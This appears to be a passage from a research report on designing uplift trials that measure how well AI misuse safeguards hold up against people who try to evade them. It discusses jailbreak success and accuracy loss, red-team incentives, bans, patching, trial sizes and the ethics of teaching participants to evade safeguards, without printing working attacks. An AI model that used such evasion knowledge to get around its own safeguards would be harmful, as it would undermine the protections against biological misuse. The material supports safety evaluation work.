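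Laboratory work limits this effect for biological threats, because cells grow at the same rate however quickly an assistant answers. The one-month rule is therefore more plausible for pathogens than for software, but a developer would need to recheck it whenever a new model removed a slow step.

### Uncertain inputs and false alarms

Clymer and colleagues call their work a "toy model" with highly uncertain parameters. They think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none, but they advise caution when a safety case depends heavily on the model's details. Better data may take time to collect, since the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that rapid development and release make it hard to test safeguards under realistic conditions or gather systematic data on how well they work.

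The results can depend greatly on how attackers' time is distributed. Each row below has the same mean of 6 weeks, and the attack still needs 40 requests.

| How long attackers persist | Share who finish without safeguards | Share who finish with a week of evasion per 10 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential distribution | 51% | 26% |
| Evenly spread between 4 and 8 weeks | 100% | 0% |
| 90% stop after 2 weeks, 10% after 42 weeks | 10% | 10% |

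The same safeguards prevent about half of the attacks in the first row, all of them in the second and none in the third, so experts could agree on the average and still disagree completely about whether the safeguards work. The third row is the most worrying because the people who might attempt a catastrophic attack plausibly consist of a few who are highly determined and many who soon give up.

If a cautious developer chooses pessimistic values for every input, the errors multiply. Doubling each of the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage makes the estimated risk eight times as high. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies needlessly. After several false alarms, a developer might also find it harder to get its own staff to restrict access within a month when the danger is real.

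## Ways to build the safeguarded arm

Clymer and colleagues' uplift model does not need a safeguarded arm. A developer can measure how much uplift a helpful-only model gives, measure separately how long the safeguards take to evade, and combine the results. This is cheaper than testing both together and probably good enough for many decisions. But it relies on assumptions that researchers can check only by having the same people face both the safeguards and the task.

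### Measuring uplift and safeguards separately

Running two separate studies has practical advantages. Researchers can recruit novices for the task and specialists for the attack, and nobody has to encourage novices to evade safeguards. A developer that changes a filter needs only a new red-team exercise, not another laboratory trial as slow and expensive as Active Site's. The AI Security Institute supports dividing the work further by testing safeguards separately, because testing them all at once is often impractical.

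The approach assumes that the helpful-only version is at least as capable as the product. But *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that models with safeguards sometimes score higher than versions without them, perhaps because training a model to answer everything damages its other abilities.

Combining separate studies of evasion and task performance also assumes that the effort people need to evade safeguards is independent of their skill at the task. Suppose 20% of people could get past the safeguards in the time available, and 20% could complete the task with unrestricted answers. If the two abilities are independent, 4% of people have both (0.2 × 0.2), but the true figure could be anywhere from zero, if the two groups don't overlap, to 20%, if they are the same people. In general, if the two shares are p and q, the share with both abilities lies between max(0, p + q − 1) and min(p, q). Separate studies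 cannot narrow this range because nobody takes part in both.

The ability to evade the safeguards and the ability to do the task are probably linked. Patience helps with both, and someone who knows some biology is better at noticing that an answer is wrong. If they are linked, the separate approach underestimates the risk from people who work alone. The link matters less for groups, whose members can divide the work. If the abilities are independent, 13% of pairs have both between them, compared with 4% of individuals.

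Researchers could check whether skill at the task is linked to skill at getting past a model's refusals, without building a full safeguarded arm. After the main trial, they could ask participants in the helpful-only arm to spend a day trying to get a model to answer harmless questions it has been trained to refuse. If the people who did well at the task also did well at this, analysts should not treat the two abilities as independent.

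### Whether evaded answers are as good

The separate approach also assumes that an answer obtained by evading safeguards is as useful as an unrestricted one. This is hard to test with harmful questions, because grading the answers takes rare expertise. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided the problem by making models refuse maths problems and multiple-choice biology questions with known answers. They then used eight existing attacks to get answers anyway and measured the loss of accuracy:

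jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the attack) / original accuracy

*The Jailbreak Tax* measured accuracy only on the questions that the attacked model answered, so a refusal did not count as a wrong answer. The tax, which is the share of a model's original accuracy lost after an attack, ranged from almost nothing to 92%. In one test, a model that had solved 94% of school maths problems solved about 8% after the most damaging attack. How often an attack got answers did not predict how accurate they were, and larger models did not lose less accuracy than smaller ones.

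A skilled attacker can choose a method that does little damage, so the average loss across methods is a poor guide to how much they would lose. It may be a better guide for a novice who uses the first method that works and cannot tell a good answer from a bad one.

Newer models lose much less accuracy when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers, on five Claude models. The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% at maximum reasoning effort. The strongest attack got past Anthropic's filters on 92% to 100% of a set of harmful biology requests and reduced accuracy by less than 5% on the models those filters protect. Zhu and colleagues recommend that safety cases not rely on jailbreaks making a model much less capable.

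That is sound advice, although their averages may understate how much a novice would lose. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking the question and reported the best score, which they could identify only because they had the correct answers. Accuracy also fell more on questions that required reasoning than on those that required recall. In a preliminary test on a task with many steps, a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 lost 40% on average.

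Small losses in accuracy can add up over a long project. Suppose a project needs ten correct answers, and an unrestricted model gets each one right 95% of the time. The chance that all ten are right is 60%. If a jailbreak reduces the model's accuracy by 7.7% in relative terms, the chance falls to 27%, and if it reduces it by 2%, the chance is 49%. This assumes that nobody notices and corrects a mistake.

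A developer that ignores the jailbreak tax will usually overestimate risk, which is a tolerable error in a safety case. A developer that wants to lower its risk estimate to account for the tax should measure it on its own model, with the best available jailbreaks and a task as long as the real one. The independence assumption is more dangerous because it can make the estimated risk too low, so it is the better reason to build a safeguarded arm.

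### Five designs

The table compares five ways to build the safeguarded arm. It lists the likely error of each, relative to the uplift for attackers who have had time to adapt.

| Design | What it estimates | Likely error | Cost | Main hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users with a fixed model | Uplift for people who have barely adapted | Too low | Lowest: one extra arm | Low, since participants get little practice |
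| Repeated rounds with feedback and pay for success | Uplift for people who adapt on their own | Too low if attackers share methods | Highest: weeks of paid work | Participants become better at evasion |
| Novices with access supplied by a red team | Uplift for novices who can use an expert's jailbreak | Too high for people who work alone | High: a red team on call | A working jailbreak could leak |
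| Helpful-only model with imposed delays | Effect of lost time on persistence and success | Usually too high | Moderate: one trial can test several delays | Participants get unrestricted answers |
| Menu of several models | What one more model adds to the others | Either way, depending on the menu | Moderate: accounts and detailed logs | Participants may break other developers' rules |

A trial of ordinary users is most informative when it finds a lot of uplift, as Zhang and colleagues' trial did, because a small gain might mean only that people gave up.

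Repeated rounds give participants time to learn, but the control arm must have the same number of rounds. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten novices could each attempt a procedure twice. With ChatGPT, three of five succeeded on the first attempt and one more on the second. Without it, one of five succeeded on the first attempt and one more on the second, although the paper gives this group's total as three. Practice helped both groups, so a trial that gave extra rounds only to the model arm would count some of this learning as uplift.

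Researchers should pay participants for completing the task, not for getting past the safeguards. Otherwise, participants might keep attacking a filter when a textbook would be quicker. Nobody knows what bonus would match a real attacker's motivation, but researchers could randomly offer some participants $200 and others $1,000. If the larger bonus made people much more persistent, the study's result would depend heavily on the stakes, and researchers should not apply it to highly motivated attackers without adjusting it.

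When a red team supplies access, the novices write the requests, and a red-teamer uses a jailbreak to get each answer and returns it unedited. The novices never see the jailbreak. Comparing this group with a helpful-only arm measures how much the jailbreak tax affects performance on a whole task, which question-by-question tests cannot do. The design also tests whether novices can use the answers an expert extracts. They may not be able to, since Zhang and colleagues found that novices with models did worse than the models alone on some sets of tasks.

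Researchers can also build the safeguarded arm by giving participants a helpful-only model and delaying its answers for as long as the red team needed to get them, based on the evasion cost curve. They can randomly assign different delays and see how many people quit at each one. They can also test delays longer than any current safeguard causes, which would help them predict the effect of a stricter one.

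But waiting is less discouraging than failing. A participant who knows an answer will arrive tomorrow can do something else until then, while a real attacker may work all day and get nothing. Researchers could make the delay more realistic by having participants solve puzzles of unpredictable length to earn each answer. The answers would be better than most jailbroken ones, so the estimate would probably still be too high.

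The safeguarded arm can give participants several models, to test what happens when people can take a refused request elsewhere. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* found that providers' own safeguards refused 33.1% of a set of legitimate biology questions put to Claude Opus 4.8 and none of those put to Gemini 3.5. If participants had both models, many of Claude's refusals would make little difference, because participants could ask Gemini instead.

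The control arm needs the same menu without the new model. A small difference between the arms could mean that the new model's safeguards work or that the other models already provide the same help. Adding a third arm that has the same menu but a helpful-only version of the new model would distinguish these explanations. Researchers could first use weaker models as stand-ins for attackers to find which menus are worth testing with people.

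Repeated rounds come closest to measuring the adapted uplift needed for a release decision. Imposed delays are better for comparing many possible safeguards cheaply, and supplied access is better if the main worry is a jailbreak that spreads.

### Bans and patches in a trial

Bans are awkward to include in a red-team test because a banned red-teamer stops producing results, so Clymer and colleagues test them separately. In their main test, red-teamers who break the rules learn that they would have been banned but keep their accounts, and the developer adds time to their scores. A second red team finds out how much time to add by trying to get past the identity checks and open new accounts. Experts then adjust the figure for illegal methods that the team cannot try.

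An uplift trial needs to show whether people come back after a ban, so adding time to their scores afterwards is not enough. If the separate test finds that regaining access takes six hours, the researchers should lock a banned participant's account for six working hours and allow other tools in the meantime. Participants will probably return more often than real attackers would, because a lockout in a study carries no risk of a police report.

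If a developer patches jailbreaks daily, a red-teamer who finds a universal jailbreak could get every request answered before the next patch, while a novice in the middle of a real project could use only about three answers in that time. The developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper therefore patches during the test after 24 hours or three answers, whichever comes first.

If red-teamers rarely find jailbreaks, there will be few patches to study. Clymer and colleagues suggest making several variations of each jailbreak and giving them to different red-teamers. This provides more observations of what people do after a patch, but observations based on the same jailbreak are not independent, because its variations all come from one discovery.

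A trial also has to keep one participant's jailbreak from affecting the others. If researchers patched the model for everyone after each jailbreak, the task would get harder for the rest of the group. They could instead block similar inputs only on the account of the person who found the jailbreak. Blocking is a rough substitute for retraining, and researchers would need to check beforehand that it is about as hard to get around as a retrained model.

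### Choosing and equipping the red team

Clymer and colleagues want red-teamers who are better at evading safeguards than the novices they represent. In their proposal, the developer hires contractors with a record of getting past safeguards and adds variety by recruiting members of the public through a bounty programme. Contractors get a flat wage plus a bonus that grows with the risk they demonstrate, while bounty participants are paid only for answers. The developer drops contractors who do much worse than the others, and nobody on the team may own shares in the company, since a shareholder could profit from a release.

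Red-teamers also get at least the resources a novice would have, including the internet, other AI models, a cash budget and any public information about the safeguards. Apart from routine patching, the developer does not train its safeguards on the team's attempts, because the safeguards could then become unusually good at stopping that team.

The grading rules can change the result as much as the team's skill. Clymer and colleagues describe three options:

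- Red-teamers don't know the correct answers and lose heavily for each wrong submission. This is the most realistic option, but it fails if they have seen the questions before.
- They don't know the answers but can submit freely, perhaps once every five minutes. Clymer and colleagues choose this option.
- They know the answers in advance, which makes it much easier to see where the model is wrong.

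Even a well-paid red team has far less time than all possible attackers together. Twenty red-teamers working 40 hours each spend 800 hours, while 1,000 users working 16 hours each would spend 16,000. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) argues for giving red teams extra advantages to compensate, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or filters that block less. It also recommends keeping the red team separate from the people who build the safeguards, so that the two groups do not share blind spots.

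Combining several advantages can exaggerate the risk. Suppose evasion takes 40 hours under realistic conditions, and each of three advantages halves that time, leaving five hours. If the time attackers are willing to spend follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 20 hours, 14% would persist for 40 hours and 78% for five. A developer might withhold a useful model because of that difference, the kind of false alarm Clymer and colleagues warn about.

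Giving red-teamers inside knowledge is better than loosening the filter because it distorts the result less. A jailbreak found with inside knowledge still has to work on the real product, but one that works against a loosened filter may fail against the normal one. Testers should therefore retry any jailbreak from a loosened system on the real one. They should also report evasion times with and without each advantage. The time measured with an advantage is useful as a cautious limit, but researchers who use it to set delays in an uplift trial should not present the trial's result as a best estimate. Shah and colleagues note that more research is needed to relate the difficulty of getting past safeguards to overall risk.

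### A two-stage trial

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* provides a plan into which such a trial can fit. As the AI Security Institute explains, the developer should:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, and against whom.
2. Describe the safeguards it plans to use.
3. Gather evidence that they are sufficient, partly through outside testers or reviewers.
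4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough.

In this invented example, the developer requires that the safeguarded model add less than 15 percentage points to the success rate of novices with 40 hours to work. The safeguards are refusal training, filters, bans and patches.

The trial needs a harmless task that the safeguards still block. The developer can follow Nikolić and colleagues by extending its safeguards to a harmless subject. Before the trial, vetted red-teamers check that evasion takes about as long on this subject as on the dangerous one. The check matters because Nikolić and colleagues' methods varied in strength, with models refusing between 69.5% and 99.6% of the maths questions. The Los Alamos researchers add that few people in the control group should be able to finish the task, since otherwise the trial has little room to show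 uplift.

In stage one, 20 red-teamers spend 40 hours each attacking the system, and a separate team of five tests the bans. If none of the 20 finds a universal jailbreak, that is only moderately reassuring, because the success rate among similar people with the same amount of time could still be as high as 14% (the upper bound at 95% confidence).

In stage two, the researchers randomly assign 225 novices to three arms of 75: internet-only, helpful-only and safeguarded. Participants work eight hours a week for five weeks and get a new task of the same kind each week, in random order. They learn their score after each task and earn a bonus for each one they complete. The main result is the success rate on the fifth task, regardless of how participants reached the answer. The first task gives an estimate for people who have barely adapted. If stage one produced a universal jailbreak, a fourth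 arm of 75 gets answers through the red team.

Arms of 75 people are large enough to detect a large uplift or, if the uplift is small, to show that it is below 15 points. If 10% of the control arm and 30% of the safeguarded arm would succeed, 62 people per arm give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the true rates are 10% and 12%, about 72 per arm give an 80% chance that the upper limit of a 90% confidence interval for the uplift falls below 15 points. Arms of 75 are far too small to measure a modest effect of the safeguards. Distinguishing a 40% success rate in the helpful-only arm from 30% in the safeguarded arm would take about 356 people per arm.

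With all four arms, the trial would have 300 participants and 12,000 hours of work. At $30 an hour, wages would come to $360,000 before bonuses. The trial would be large for the field, though smaller than the one Gupta and colleagues ran.

The researchers also need to decide in advance what they will do if the model changes. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* shows the danger of a rule that is too strict. Its plan for one replication named a particular model and prohibited any substitute. The model became unavailable before the study had collected any results, so the replication could not go ahead. A more flexible rule for the two-stage trial could be:

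- Run participants in three groups, each with 25 people per arm, and ask the developer for a versioned snapshot that will last for the whole trial.
- Send the same 200 test requests to the system every week. If the refusal rate changes by 10 points or more, and a repeat test confirms it, finish the current group and analyse later groups separately.
- If the developer withdraws the snapshot, move every arm that uses the model to a successor named in advance, on the same day. Report results from before and after the change separately.
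- Do not combine results across versions for the main conclusion unless the plan specified how to do so before the trial began.

The requirement is met only if the upper limit of the confidence interval is below 15 points, so a small estimate with a wide interval does not pass. After release, the developer repeats stage one whenever it makes a major change to the safeguards, and stage two when a new model is substantially more capable.

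### What to report

*STREAM (ChemBio)* is mainly about benchmark tests, but many of its requirements also suit a safeguarded arm. They cover how well a study is reported, so a badly designed trial could still meet them.

| Required by STREAM | What a safeguarded arm should add |
|---|---|
| Model version and active safeguards | Filter settings, ban rules, patch schedule and the date of every change |
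| Number of people, their background and how researchers recruited them | Experience with AI models and with evading safeguards |
| Time, resources and incentives | What the bonus rewarded, and hours spent on evasion and on the task |
| Results and their uncertainty | Refusals, retries, switches, bans and departures in each arm |
| Findings that would have changed the conclusion, and whether the developer registered them in advance | The rule for model updates and any departures from it |

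The logs should also record which safeguard stopped each request, as *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* does. Suppose the model refuses 30 of 100 requests, and a filter then blocks 20 of the remaining 70. If a report gives only the total of 50, readers might credit the filter with all of them.

Reports should also state the estimand in full. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* points out that the label "uplift study" specifies neither the design nor the estimand.

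Some of these details, such as which approaches took the least time, could help attackers. STREAM recommends leaving sensitive details out of the public report, giving them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publishing a statement from that body. Readers then have some assurance that the missing details support the conclusion.

### The ethics of training participants to evade safeguards

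The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) recommended that developers teach red teams common ways to bypass safeguards and have them work in realistic conditions. Teaching these methods is reasonable for specialists whom the developer has vetted and hired. It is harder to justify for novices in a trial, because few of them have any reason to learn the skill and they would keep it even after the developer patched the model.

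Real attackers can learn to evade safeguards, so a trial that prevents participants from learning may wrongly suggest that a model is safe. This justifies training participants, but only as much as the decision requires. If researchers can answer the question by imposing delays or supplying access, they do not need to teach novices about evasion. If the trial has to include learning, participants can practise on a harmless subject and work separately so that methods do not spread among them. Their skills might still transfer to dangerous subjects, so researchers should screen applicants and limit the training to what is already public.

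Participants who repeatedly try to evade safeguards on their personal accounts could lose those accounts or come under suspicion, so researchers should supply accounts and get the developer's written permission. If participants can choose among several models, researchers need permission from each model's developer.

Informed consent can distort the measurement, because people who know that a study is about evading safeguards may try harder after a refusal than they otherwise would. A fully informed group is therefore no longer naive. Researchers could tell everyone that the model may refuse some requests and that they may keep trying, without saying that the study is mainly about persistence. An ethics board should decide whether that is enough disclosure. The Los Alamos researchers obtained formal approval and written consent for their pilot, and recommend outside review even where the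 law does not require it.

Before the first session, the researchers also need to agree on a procedure for handling any jailbreak that participants discover. They should report it privately to the developer, and to other developers whose models it might affect, before publishing results. In September 2025, the AI Security Institute published work on adapting cybersecurity disclosure practices to AI safeguards. The procedure should specify who may see the logs and when they will be deleted, because a complete record of successful attempts would be more useful to an attacker than anything a single participant remembers.
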